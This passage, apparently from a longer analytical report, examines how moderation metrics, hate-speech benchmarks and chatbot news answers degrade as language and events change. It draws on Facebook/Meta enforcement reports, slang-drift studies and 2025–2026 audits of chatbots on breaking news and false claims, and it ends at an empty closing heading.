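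In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook could not calculate prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity. Rosen explained that the company had prioritized removing harmful content over some measurement. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, so a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would not have changed the published figure. Facebook did not publish prevalence for hate speech, and civil rights groups complained that this made its removal counts less meaningful, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* (2020).

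Appeals almost disappeared too. Facebook could not always offer them, so many users could only register their disagreement, and Facebook told them it probably would not review the post again. Rosen reported that staff did review many of these cases and restored some posts. Facebook also restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism before any user appealed, equal to about 6% of the quarter's terrorism removals, so some internal checks were still finding mistakes.

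Masks and COVID-19 had made models less reliable, but NIST and the Michigan researchers could still test them. At Facebook, the shortage of human reviewers meant that software made more moderation decisions while many of the people who measured its mistakes were unavailable.

### Why a rising proactive rate can mislead

One measure did survive, and it improved. The proactive rate is the share of actions on content that Facebook found before any user reported it:

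proactive rate = P / (P + R)

Of the company's actions on hate speech, the share taken on content it found before users reported it rose from 89% in the first quarter of 2020 to 95% in the second. The remaining actions followed user reports.

The formula includes only content on which Facebook acted. Posts that everybody missed are in neither P nor R, and a harmless post that the software wrongly removed adds to P as if it were a success. Suppose the software finds 80 posts and users report another 20:

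| | P | R | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Software also removes 200 harmless posts | 280 | 20 | 93% |
| Too few reviewers to handle most user reports | 80 | 5 | 94% |

The rate rises in both lower rows, even though the company has become less accurate in one and is neglecting its users' reports in the other.

Facebook's figures imply that its actions on hate speech it found before users reported it rose from about 8.5 million in the first quarter to 21.3 million in the second. Actions after user reports also rose slightly, from about 1.1 million to 1.2 million, so neglected reports don't explain Facebook's increase for hate speech. The software was clearly removing far more, but Facebook published no figure that could show whether it was right to remove the extra 13 million or so posts.

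The proactive rate is still useful for showing how often Facebook acts before a user complains. But Facebook (2021) also presented the rise in its proactive rate for hate speech, from 24% in late 2017 to 97% in late 2020, as evidence of rapid technical progress. On a press call the same day, recorded in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), Rosen called prevalence the company's main measure because it captures "not what we took down but what we missed".

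Even prevalence can improve for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of removals. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) gave Facebook's first figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September. The figure fell to 0.07% to 0.08% the next quarter, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) attributed the drop mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in people's feeds. Prevalence also leaves out wrongful removals, because removed posts get no views.

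### A mistake that Facebook's own checks missed

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign. Facebook's software removed the post for nudity, although the rules specifically allowed such pictures. The user appealed, but Facebook restored the post only in December, after the campaign had ended and the Oversight Board, a body Facebook had created to review its decisions, had taken up the case. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, Facebook had not known about the error until the Board raised it.

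The Board argued that such errors would disproportionately affect women, because the nudity rules treat male and female nipples differently. It recommended that Facebook continuously check a representative sample of automated removals and publish how many it reversed after human review. The sample would include removals that users never appealed.

Meta replied in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that breast cancer posts were rare compared with posts that broke the nudity rules, so its software had fewer examples to learn from. It also said it typically automated removals only when the software was at least as accurate as its reviewers. Both statements can be true because such rare posts barely affect average accuracy. Meta gave no test results and said it needed more time to decide what to publish about automated removals.

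### When the reviewers and measures came back

YouTube was bringing back more reviewers by September 2020. Many of Facebook's reviewers were working from home by August, but in February 2021 Rosen said the workforce was still returning slowly. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content rose to 1.3 million in the third quarter of 2020 and 2.5 million in the fourth, and he credited the fourth-quarter increase to extra reviewers. Appeals took longer to recover, and in February 2021 Facebook still exempted some from human review. By the last quarter of that year, it counted 769,800 appeals over hate speech alone.

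| Evidence on Facebook's moderation | Period it covers | Published | Months after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of graphic content and nudity | From July 2020 | By February 2021 | At most 11 |
| Outside audit of published figures | October–December 2021 | May 2022 | 26 |
| Share of removals that were correct | July–September 2025 | December 2025 | 69 |

Facebook had promised the audit in August 2020. Sarang (2020), in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, said it would check that the company measured and reported its figures correctly. In February 2021, Rosen described it more broadly, as an audit of "our content moderation systems" to validate the published numbers.

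The accounting firm EY carried out the audit and concluded that the figures for late 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", and that Meta's controls over them were suitably designed. EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified, labelled or removed the right content. An audited figure could therefore be calculated correctly from labels that reviewers had got wrong. The audit also did not cover 2020, when Meta had lost many of its reviewers. On the day Meta released the results, Sarang announced in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the company was also committing to measure and report the accuracy of its decisions.

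Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) finally included precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content Meta has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures are Meta's own averages across rules and languages.

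### Meta's planned move to AI review

In 2026, Meta began to give software more authority by choice. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a new system has consistently beaten the existing ones in tests, and to keep people in charge of evaluating it. In March 2020, the software got more authority before such testing. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) found no documented harm so far, but reports that the Oversight Board is still worried about systematic errors affecting millions of decisions.

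Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. This could make estimates cheaper and less vulnerable to a sudden loss of staff. But if similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may make the same mistakes. A threat in unfamiliar slang could then stay online and also count as harmless in the prevalence estimate, unless people label enough of the sample to notice.

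## New slang and the tests of moderation models

Unfamiliar slang also causes problems for the fixed test sets that researchers and companies use to compare moderation models, because the posts and their human-assigned labels stay the same while the language changes.

### How a model that misses the harm can score well

"Gammon" is a kind of ham, but people in Britain have also come to use the word as a political insult. A model trained on older text has mostly seen the word in connection with food, so it may treat the insult as harmless. A test set from the same period won't reveal the mistake, because none of its posts use the word in the new way. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and argues that fixed tests can make language models look safer than they are.

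An old post sometimes needs a new label because a word in it has changed meaning. In Chinese, "Android" has become an insult for people the speaker considers poor or low-class, after social media users contrasted Android owners with Apple owners. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone refusing to talk to an "Android" person. Before this concept shift, the same sentence would have been an odd remark about phones.

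Suppose a test has 1,000 posts, and 40 of them use a phrase that has since gained an insulting meaning. The original labellers marked all 40 as harmless, but readers would now take 30 of them as insults. An old model labels all 40 harmless, while an updated model flags the 30 insults. Both models get 864 of the other 960 posts right.

| | Accuracy with the old labels | Accuracy with current labels | New insults caught |
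|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90.4% | 87.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Updated model | 87.4% | 90.4% | 30 of 30 |

With the old labels, the worse model wins by three points, because its mistakes match the outdated answers.

Older detectors tend to score worse on newer posts. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) ran an earlier hate-speech model on a more recent collection of posts, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. New slang may explain only part of the drop, since two collections can also differ in topic and in how people labelled them.

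### Pandemic vocabulary and anti-Asian hate in 2020

COVID-19 produced new vocabulary within weeks, including phrases that named the virus after a country or city. People used these phrases in both news reports and abuse. *Stop Asian Hate!* (Nghiem and Morstatter, 2021) cites research that found tweets with "#chinesevirus" were more than twice as likely as those with "#covid19" to express anti-Asian sentiment. *Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems et al., 2020) tracks such tweets over 14 months and dates the first spike in hate to between 16 and 19 March 2020.

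About two months later, researchers adapted a language model to the new vocabulary. In *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020) took BERT, a general model trained mainly on Wikipedia and books, and continued its training on 22.5 million tweets about the coronavirus. The latest tweets were from 16 April, and the paper is dated 18 May. The training took only 120 hours. It needed no labels because the model learns mainly by predicting hidden words.

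Testing the model required labels, and few existed. Müller and colleagues used five labelled collections, on which the average F1 score rose from 80.2 to 83.3. None was about hate speech, and only one was about COVID-19, with tweets labelled as either news or personal stories. The tweets in that collection also came from the model's training data, though that data did not include their labels.

The first labelled dataset on anti-Asian hate had appeared on 8 May, ten days before the date on that paper. Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, reported that no such dataset had existed and that researchers could not easily reuse those on other kinds of racism. Their 26 trained annotators labelled 20,000 tweets in three weeks and marked 3,898 as hostile. A second, smaller dataset from He and colleagues followed later in May.

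Published tests of existing moderation tools took much longer. Nghiem and Morstatter collected 3,000 tweets from July to December 2020, paid crowd workers to label them, and ran them through Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective often rated the hateful tweets as not toxic, even at a threshold of 0.5, which is more sensitive than the recommended 0.7. It caught merely abusive tweets more often than hateful ones, and it rated about 16% of normal tweets as toxic.

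| Event | Date | Months after the March 2020 spike |
|---|---|---|
| First labelled tweets on anti-Asian hate (Vidgen and colleagues) | 8 May 2020 | 2 |
| Language model retrained on pandemic tweets (Müller and colleagues) | 18 May 2020 | 2 |
| Test of an existing commercial tool (Nghiem and Morstatter) | December 2021 | 21 |

The December 2021 test appears to be the first published test of its kind, although Google and the social media companies may have run private ones. Labelled tweets had been publicly available for 19 months by then, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the delay. The result is based on only 239 hateful tweets.

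### The 2025 study of Generation Alpha

Adults who followed the news could learn the phrases of 2020, but children's slang is harder for them to follow. In *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested who understands the slang of Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. Mehta belongs to that generation and was at a middle school in California.

The study used 100 expressions, of which 42 came from gaming, 34 from social media and 24 from video platforms. One was "let him cook", which can be sincere encouragement for a skilled player or mockery of somebody who is about to lose. Four language models, 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators had to explain what each expression means, how its meaning varies between platforms, and whether it could be harmful.

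| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

Adults and models understood most of the expressions but recognized fewer than half of the risks. A test of vocabulary alone would have made them look much better prepared than they were. The models recognized 66% to 76% of openly hostile uses, but only 32% to 42% of risks from expressions whose meaning had changed. Parents understood only 31% of expressions less than three months old.

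The samples are small. If the 100 expressions were a random draw, each safety score for adults and models would have a standard error of nearly five points, so Claude's four-point lead over the moderators could easily be chance. The gap of about 50 points between the young users and everyone else is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the scoring method. Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models' answers against interpretations that young users had validated, so the young users' own scores partly measure how well they agreed with each other.

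The safety question was also easier in one way than real moderation, because the prompt named an expression and asked for possible harmful meanings, while a moderation system has to judge a whole message without flagging friendly uses. The study reports 23% more false positives for expressions common among minority youth, but not the underlying rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Other researchers would find the test hard to repeat. The study identifies the models as "GPT-4", "Claude", "Gemini" and "Llama 3", without exact versions, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The expressions are also at least a year and a half old. Some have probably gone out of use or changed their meaning again, so a model that scored 90% on this list might still not understand what 12-year-olds are writing now.

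### Monitoring harm separately from overall text change

A new insult may appear in only one comment out of a thousand, so a monitor that compares the overall mix of words in this month's text with last year's could easily miss it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a monitor of overall text with four others, which track attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the share of comments that are harmful but that the model misses. An alarm from any of the five triggers an update.

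To measure overall change, the system counts short sequences of characters in old and new comments and computes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of counts. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Xin and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.30.

In the first experiment, a model trained on older reader comments was applied to 6,500 comments from 2017. The overall distance was only 0.08, but the share of comments attacking an identity group rose by 3.3 percentage points and the share of harmful comments that the model missed rose by 1.2 points, and both increases set off alarms.

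The second experiment used DynaHate, a collection of posts people wrote to challenge hate-speech detectors. Missed harm rose by 13 points, while the overall distance reached 0.28, just below the alarm threshold. This is weaker evidence for separate monitors, because an alarm set at 0.25 would have caught the change. The experiment also tested a switch to a different collection rather than change over time.

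After an alarm, the system retrains a small part of the model on 800 recent comments. Most are harmful comments that the model is likely to miss, and a quarter are harmless comments it is likely to flag by mistake. The figures below for harmless comments flagged by mistake are calculated from the published figures for accuracy and missed harm.

| Per 1,000 comments | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy |
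|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 comments, before the update | 77 | 108 | 81.5% |
| 2017 comments, after the update | 61 | 106 | 83.3% |
| DynaHate, before the update | 159 | 284 | 55.7% |
| DynaHate, after the update | 81 | 318 | 60.1% |

On the 2017 comments, the update reduced the number of harmful comments the model missed without adding false alarms. On DynaHate, it nearly halved that number, but the share of harmless comments flagged rose from 63% to about 71%. That might be acceptable if people review every flagged comment, but software that used a model like this to remove posts automatically would delete most of the harmless ones.

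Xin and colleagues also report that their selection of comments worked better than a random selection. The figures for this comparison are hard to use because the results for the random selection imply a different share of harmful comments in what should be the same test set.

The monitor for missed harm, the most direct of the five, needs fresh labels. These were available immediately in the experiments, but a live service would have to wait for its reviewers to provide them. A service that sent its reviewers home, as Facebook did in 2020, would have lost this monitor. Reviewers also have to know the new slang. If they mark a new insult as harmless, the monitor will count the model's failure to catch it as a correct answer.

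### Looking up new terms instead of retraining

A model that can search the web doesn't have to know every new term in advance. Cui and colleagues built such a system, SeTox, for Chinese. When a sentence contains a possibly new term, SeTox looks up the term with a search engine, then uses the results to judge whether the sentence is harmful and explain why. They trained SeTox once, on 1,595 examples, and it doesn't need retraining for each new term.

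One test case was "spring mountain philosophy", a phrase that appeared in February 2024 after a televised Spring Festival gala. It mocks people who scheme against the common interest. SeTox's base model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended in October 2023, made up a meaning for the phrase and misclassified it. SeTox used search and identified the phrase as an insult.

The full test had 490 harmful and 134 harmless sentences, all containing new terms. The larger models in the comparison had no access to search.

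| System | Harmful sentences detected | Detected when the base model did not know the term |
|---|---|---|
| SeTox with search | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| SeTox trained and run without search | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base model | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| Perspective API | 5.9% | 5.5% |

The published accuracy implies that SeTox wrongly flagged only two of the 134 harmless sentences, so its high detection rate did not come from flagging everything.

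Search contributed less than the headline comparison suggests. Training without search raised detection from 62% to 88%, and search added another five points, or nine for terms the base model did not know. The lead over Gemini is about five sentences out of 490, which could be chance, and Gemini might well have won if allowed to search. The result is still impressive for a small model that a company could run cheaply on many posts.

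Commercial moderation services did badly on harmful sentences with new terms. Baidu's service detected none of them, but that score is misleading. The service also flagged nothing in a separate test of ordinary toxic language, so its problem was not specific to slang.

The test may also favour systems that search the web. To decide which terms were harmful, Cui and colleagues gave another model the top nine Google results for each term, and people then checked its answers. A harmful term therefore entered the test only if web pages already explained it. An insult that has spread for only a week in one school or game may have no such page, so looking it up may not help.

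### Who should label new terms

The people who use a slang term, or are targeted with it, are the most likely to know what it means. The Generation Alpha results suggest that professional moderators often don't understand such terms. But people who know the slang may not know a company's rules, and they may disagree about what counts as harm.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, show how much the choice of labellers can matter. They recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and gave each 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless in public collections. The young people marked 3,298 as toxic, about 17% if everyone finished. They also contributed 1,794 messages of their own that they found toxic but the adult researchers did not.

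Existing tools mostly failed to reproduce these judgments. Perspective API matched the young labellers' judgments on 44% of texts, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt matched them on 61%. Labelling every text toxic would have matched about 57%. The best result, 73%, came from a model that Li and colleagues trained on the new labels and supplied with the labeller's age and gender.

The adults' labels could be right despite this. Each text apparently had only one young reader, so some of the 17% may reflect individual taste, and more than half of the participants were 19 or older. A platform for teenagers would still have good reason to collect labels from them, with parental consent and some protection from the worst material.

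One sensible approach is to ask users and targets what a post means, and then ask trained reviewers whether that meaning breaks the rules. The reviewers' answer depends on local law and policy. For instance, Cui and colleagues counted SeTox as wrong when it judged a reference to gay films safe, because they treat distributing such films as illegal. A company in another country would need a different label for the same sentence, even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

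The three teams that studied anti-Asian hate handled disagreement between labellers differently. When two labellers disagreed, as they did on 22% of tweets, Vidgen et al. sent the tweet to an expert, who sometimes chose a category that neither labeller had picked. He et al. had two students of Asian descent label their tweets, and removed the roughly one third on which the students disagreed. Nghiem and Morstatter kept the disagreement and trained their model on the share of workers who chose each label.

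Removing disputed posts from a test is risky for new slang, because labellers will disagree about a word whose meaning is changing. The remaining posts have more consistent labels but are easier, and a model can score well on them without understanding the new term.

Software can help find candidates for labelling. Ali and colleagues searched for words that people use in similar contexts to known slurs, then checked each one by hand. They rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant, and would have added these by mistake if they had skipped the check.

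### Refreshing a test set without losing the comparison

Companies could keep using an old test to choose between models if it still ranked them correctly. The rebuilt ImageNet test preserved the ranking of image classifiers, but hate-speech tests may be less dependable. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 language models on four established hate-speech tests and on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, which they scored separately for each year. The correlations between the established tests and the year-by-year Reddit test ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. With only 20 models, the 90% intervals all include zero, so there is no good evidence that models that did better on the established tests did worse on the Reddit posts. But the intervals exclude the strong positive relationship that a company would need to rely on the established tests.

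Scoring by year keeps the old results while adding new ones. The overall score is the average of the yearly F1 scores:

(1/T) · Σ F1ₜ

where T is the number of years and F1ₜ is the score for year t. The yearly scores should appear next to the average, because in a six-year test the latest year counts for only a sixth of it. A collapse from 80 to 50 in the latest year would lower the average by just five points.

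Even yearly scores can mislead if the share of hateful posts changes. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 76 in 2017 to 60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings, but a fall in the share of hateful posts may also have lowered the score. One small model in the study never correctly flagged a hateful post. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and only 29% in 2022. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 63. On the same assumption, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from 31% to 36% of harmless posts. Publishing these two rates for each year would make the comparison much clearer than publishing F1 alone.

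A new set of posts may also be harder than the old one, so testers need to run the old model on it too. Suppose an old model scores 90% on posts from 2024 and 80% on posts from 2026, and its replacement scores 86% on the 2026 posts. The replacement is six points better on current language, but testers who never ran the old model on the 2026 posts would see only a drop from 90% to 86%. The comparison requires a working copy of the old model, which may be impossible to keep if the model is a commercial service that its owner updates without notice.

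Old posts whose meaning has changed need a second, dated label alongside the original. Testers can then calculate scores with each set of labels, as in the 1,000-post example, and see whether a lower score comes from the model or from the relabelling.

Testers can sometimes add new words without collecting new labels. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which a recent word replaces an older one with the same meaning, so the right answer should stay the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective API in 3%. Like NIST's digital masks, this method is quick because the old labels remain valid, but it can't test a word such as "gammon", whose new meaning changes the right answer.

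Vidgen and colleagues tried to make their labels last longer by replacing specific hashtags with general themes before annotators saw the tweets. A tag that blamed China for the virus, for example, became a neutral marker for "East Asia and virus". This makes a model less likely to rely on tags that may soon disappear, but it also removes some of the new vocabulary from the test. To test whether a model interprets the original hashtags correctly, testers would need a separate, dated set of posts that contain them.

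## Chatbots and events after their training data ends

Chatbots such as ChatGPT handle recent news much as SeTox handles new slang, by looking it up. Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model learns nothing from training about later events. People may keep using the model for a year or more after that date.

### Search as adaptation without retraining

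A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine and adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model answers from both. The model itself does not change, so the chatbot can use a news story minutes after a newspaper publishes it.

To answer a question about recent events, a chatbot has to detect that the question depends on them, run a search, choose sources that contain the answer, and let those sources override what the model learned in training. The last step matters because news often causes a concept shift. For example, the correct answer to "Has the United States captured Nicolás Maduro?" changed from no on 2 January 2026 to yes the next day.

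### The morning of 3 January 2026

Early that Saturday, US forces attacked Venezuela and flew its president, Maduro, out of the country. Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump announced the capture on social media hours after the attack. WIRED then asked the free versions of leading chatbots about it. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Marcus, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini did not.

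"That didn't happen," ChatGPT answered. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

WIRED called such answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a September 2024 knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center, which studies technology and journalism at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center's researchers asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

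That is probably right, but OpenAI may also have patched ChatGPT. Marcus suspected it had when he got correct answers only a couple of hours after reading about WIRED's test. Either way, ChatGPT most likely failed on 3 January because it didn't search.

Perplexity's failure also seems to have started early in the process. A company spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the question got less computing power. The answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so Perplexity may have skipped the search or relied on old pages.

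The first test and the apparent fix both came within hours. But the test was one question on one morning, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time, so the result can't show which chatbot is generally best at breaking news.

### Accuracy on the day's news

Five weeks later, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). From 9 to 22 February, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories, in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average. The researchers also asked four of the chatbots 100 English questions each, all containing a subtle false premise, such as a figure credited to the wrong organization.

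| Chatbot | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – |

Search accounted for much of the accuracy. On the North American questions, chatbots scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. (Guessing would score 20%.)

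The ordinary questions were easier than the ones people ask in real life. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The questions also stated the date, as in "Today is February 10, 2026", which is a strong hint that the chatbot should search. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well chatbots decide whether to search, the decision ChatGPT probably got wrong on 3 January.

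Once the chatbots searched, their main problem was finding the right source. In 39% of the errors, they found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% they used a source on the same topic that gave different details. They misread the correct source in only 3%. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, chatbots answered 10–12% from English-language sources, while the BBC Hindi story gave 7%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

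### Deciding when to search

Searching takes time and money, so most chatbots do it only for some questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested that decision with 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. Its instructions limited searches to current or obscure information, which may have made it too cautious.

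The wording of the question mattered too. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored how the models handled news questions on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 when the question contained a time clue, such as "recent" or a year, and less than 0.60 when it didn't.

A request may depend on recent news without mentioning it. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on people who had died or left office between February and June 2026. One was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March. They asked directly whether he was alive, and also made an indirect request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. An answer to the indirect request was wrong if it recommended Hoare.

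When models used the companies' own search tools and reasoned at length, their accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 points lower for indirect requests than for direct questions. The gap was typically 40.5 points when they reasoned briefly. For people who had left office, the gaps were 15 and 19 points respectively. These figures overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers kept only requests for which a model without search had named the person every time.

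Most failures involving deaths occurred because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped mainly by leading the model to run such searches. With a standard search tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect requests about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. This makes Perplexity's explanation plausible, since a model that uses less computing power on a question may also search less.

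### When to believe a search result

A chatbot will deny real news if it relies too heavily on its training data, and repeat hoaxes if it accepts every search result. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events, each with a short passage that supported either the right answer or an invented one. GPT-5.1 adopted the invented answer 43% of the time for events before its knowledge cutoff and 92% of the time for later events. Across the six models, the rate for later events ranged from 72% to 94%. A model can use information from training to reject a false story, but it has no such information about events after its cutoff.

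Telling models to check the passage helped little. One prompt asked them to assess whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline. GPT-5.1 still adopted 91% of the invented answers about events after its training data ended. For earlier events, the share rose from 43% to 75%, because the prompt also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge.

A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered most of the correct answers about earlier events. But the same prompt could do harm when the model's knowledge is out of date, as it was about Maduro. Real chatbots can compare several articles, which should make them harder to fool than models given a single passage, but there may be few articles to compare in the first hours after an event.

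### Audits with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on 10 false claims that are spreading online. It uses three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard (2025) reported that 10 chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025. In January 2026, the figure for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

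NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard in mid-July. Six chatbots answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Google's AI summaries also debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to do so.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

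| Audit | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Tested August 2025 | 35% of answers repeated a false claim |
| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | 45% of answers had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | Tested January 2026 | Over 28% of answers repeated a false claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Tested July 2026 | About 25% of answers failed to debunk a false story clearly |

The EBU figure counts poor sourcing, so it isn't comparable with the others. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

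NewsGuard uses new claims each time, and NPR left out the requests designed to get around safeguards, so these differences may explain some of the steady progress that the other three figures seem to show. Each chatbot gives only 30 answers per NewsGuard audit, three for each of 10 claims. At an error rate of 35%, the standard error for one chatbot is nearly nine percentage points.

Repeating propaganda is a harm, so these audits are partly safety evaluations, but they don't cover the dangerous behaviour that AI companies test for separately. Because NewsGuard tests only false claims, a chatbot that denied every claim, true or false, would get a perfect score.

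### What chatbots gained and lost by answering

Chatbots used to decline many questions about the news because of their knowledge cutoffs or because the topic was sensitive. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they stopped declining as they adopted web search. The last two rows below are calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

| Per 100 prompts about false claims | August 2024 | August 2025 |
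|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |
| False answers as a share of all answers given | 26% | 35% |

For every 100 prompts, users got 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. NewsGuard's headline, that false information had nearly doubled, omits the increase in correct answers. Its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. That drop looks like a clear improvement, but the change was an improvement only if a false answer does little more harm than a refusal.

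Answering more questions explains only part of the increase in false answers. If chatbots had answered every prompt as accurately as the ones they did answer in 2024, 26% of their answers would have been false. The questions they used to decline may have been harder, the claims in 2025 may have been more convincing, or web search may have led chatbots to bad sources. NewsGuard blames the sources, including websites that Russian propagandists set up to mislead chatbots.

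Refusing to answer can be the best option a chatbot has. If ChatGPT had replied on 3 January that it had no information after September 2024, the reply would have been unhelpful but honest. Refusals can also keep news from users. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

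### Why old questions say little about the first hours

Models can answer many fixed questions from memory. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models without internet access on FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers researchers keep up to date. Gemini 3 Pro got 74% right, but only 20.5% on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. A good score on FreshQA may reflect knowledge that doesn't help after a sudden event.

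Search is also easier once the facts have settled and many sites have reported them. Even LiveNewsBench doesn't test the first hours after an event, because it draws on articles published up to 11 days later and leaves out questions whose answers may change.

A model's score may not apply to the chatbot people use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on LiveNewsBench with the researchers' search software but 40% with Anthropic's search service. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% to 90% when it switched from the researchers' software to OpenAI's search service.

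Companies can also fix individual failures once they know about them. After NPR shared the queries that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That protects people who ask those exact questions, but it doesn't show that Bing would handle the next false story any better.

### What a standing test would need

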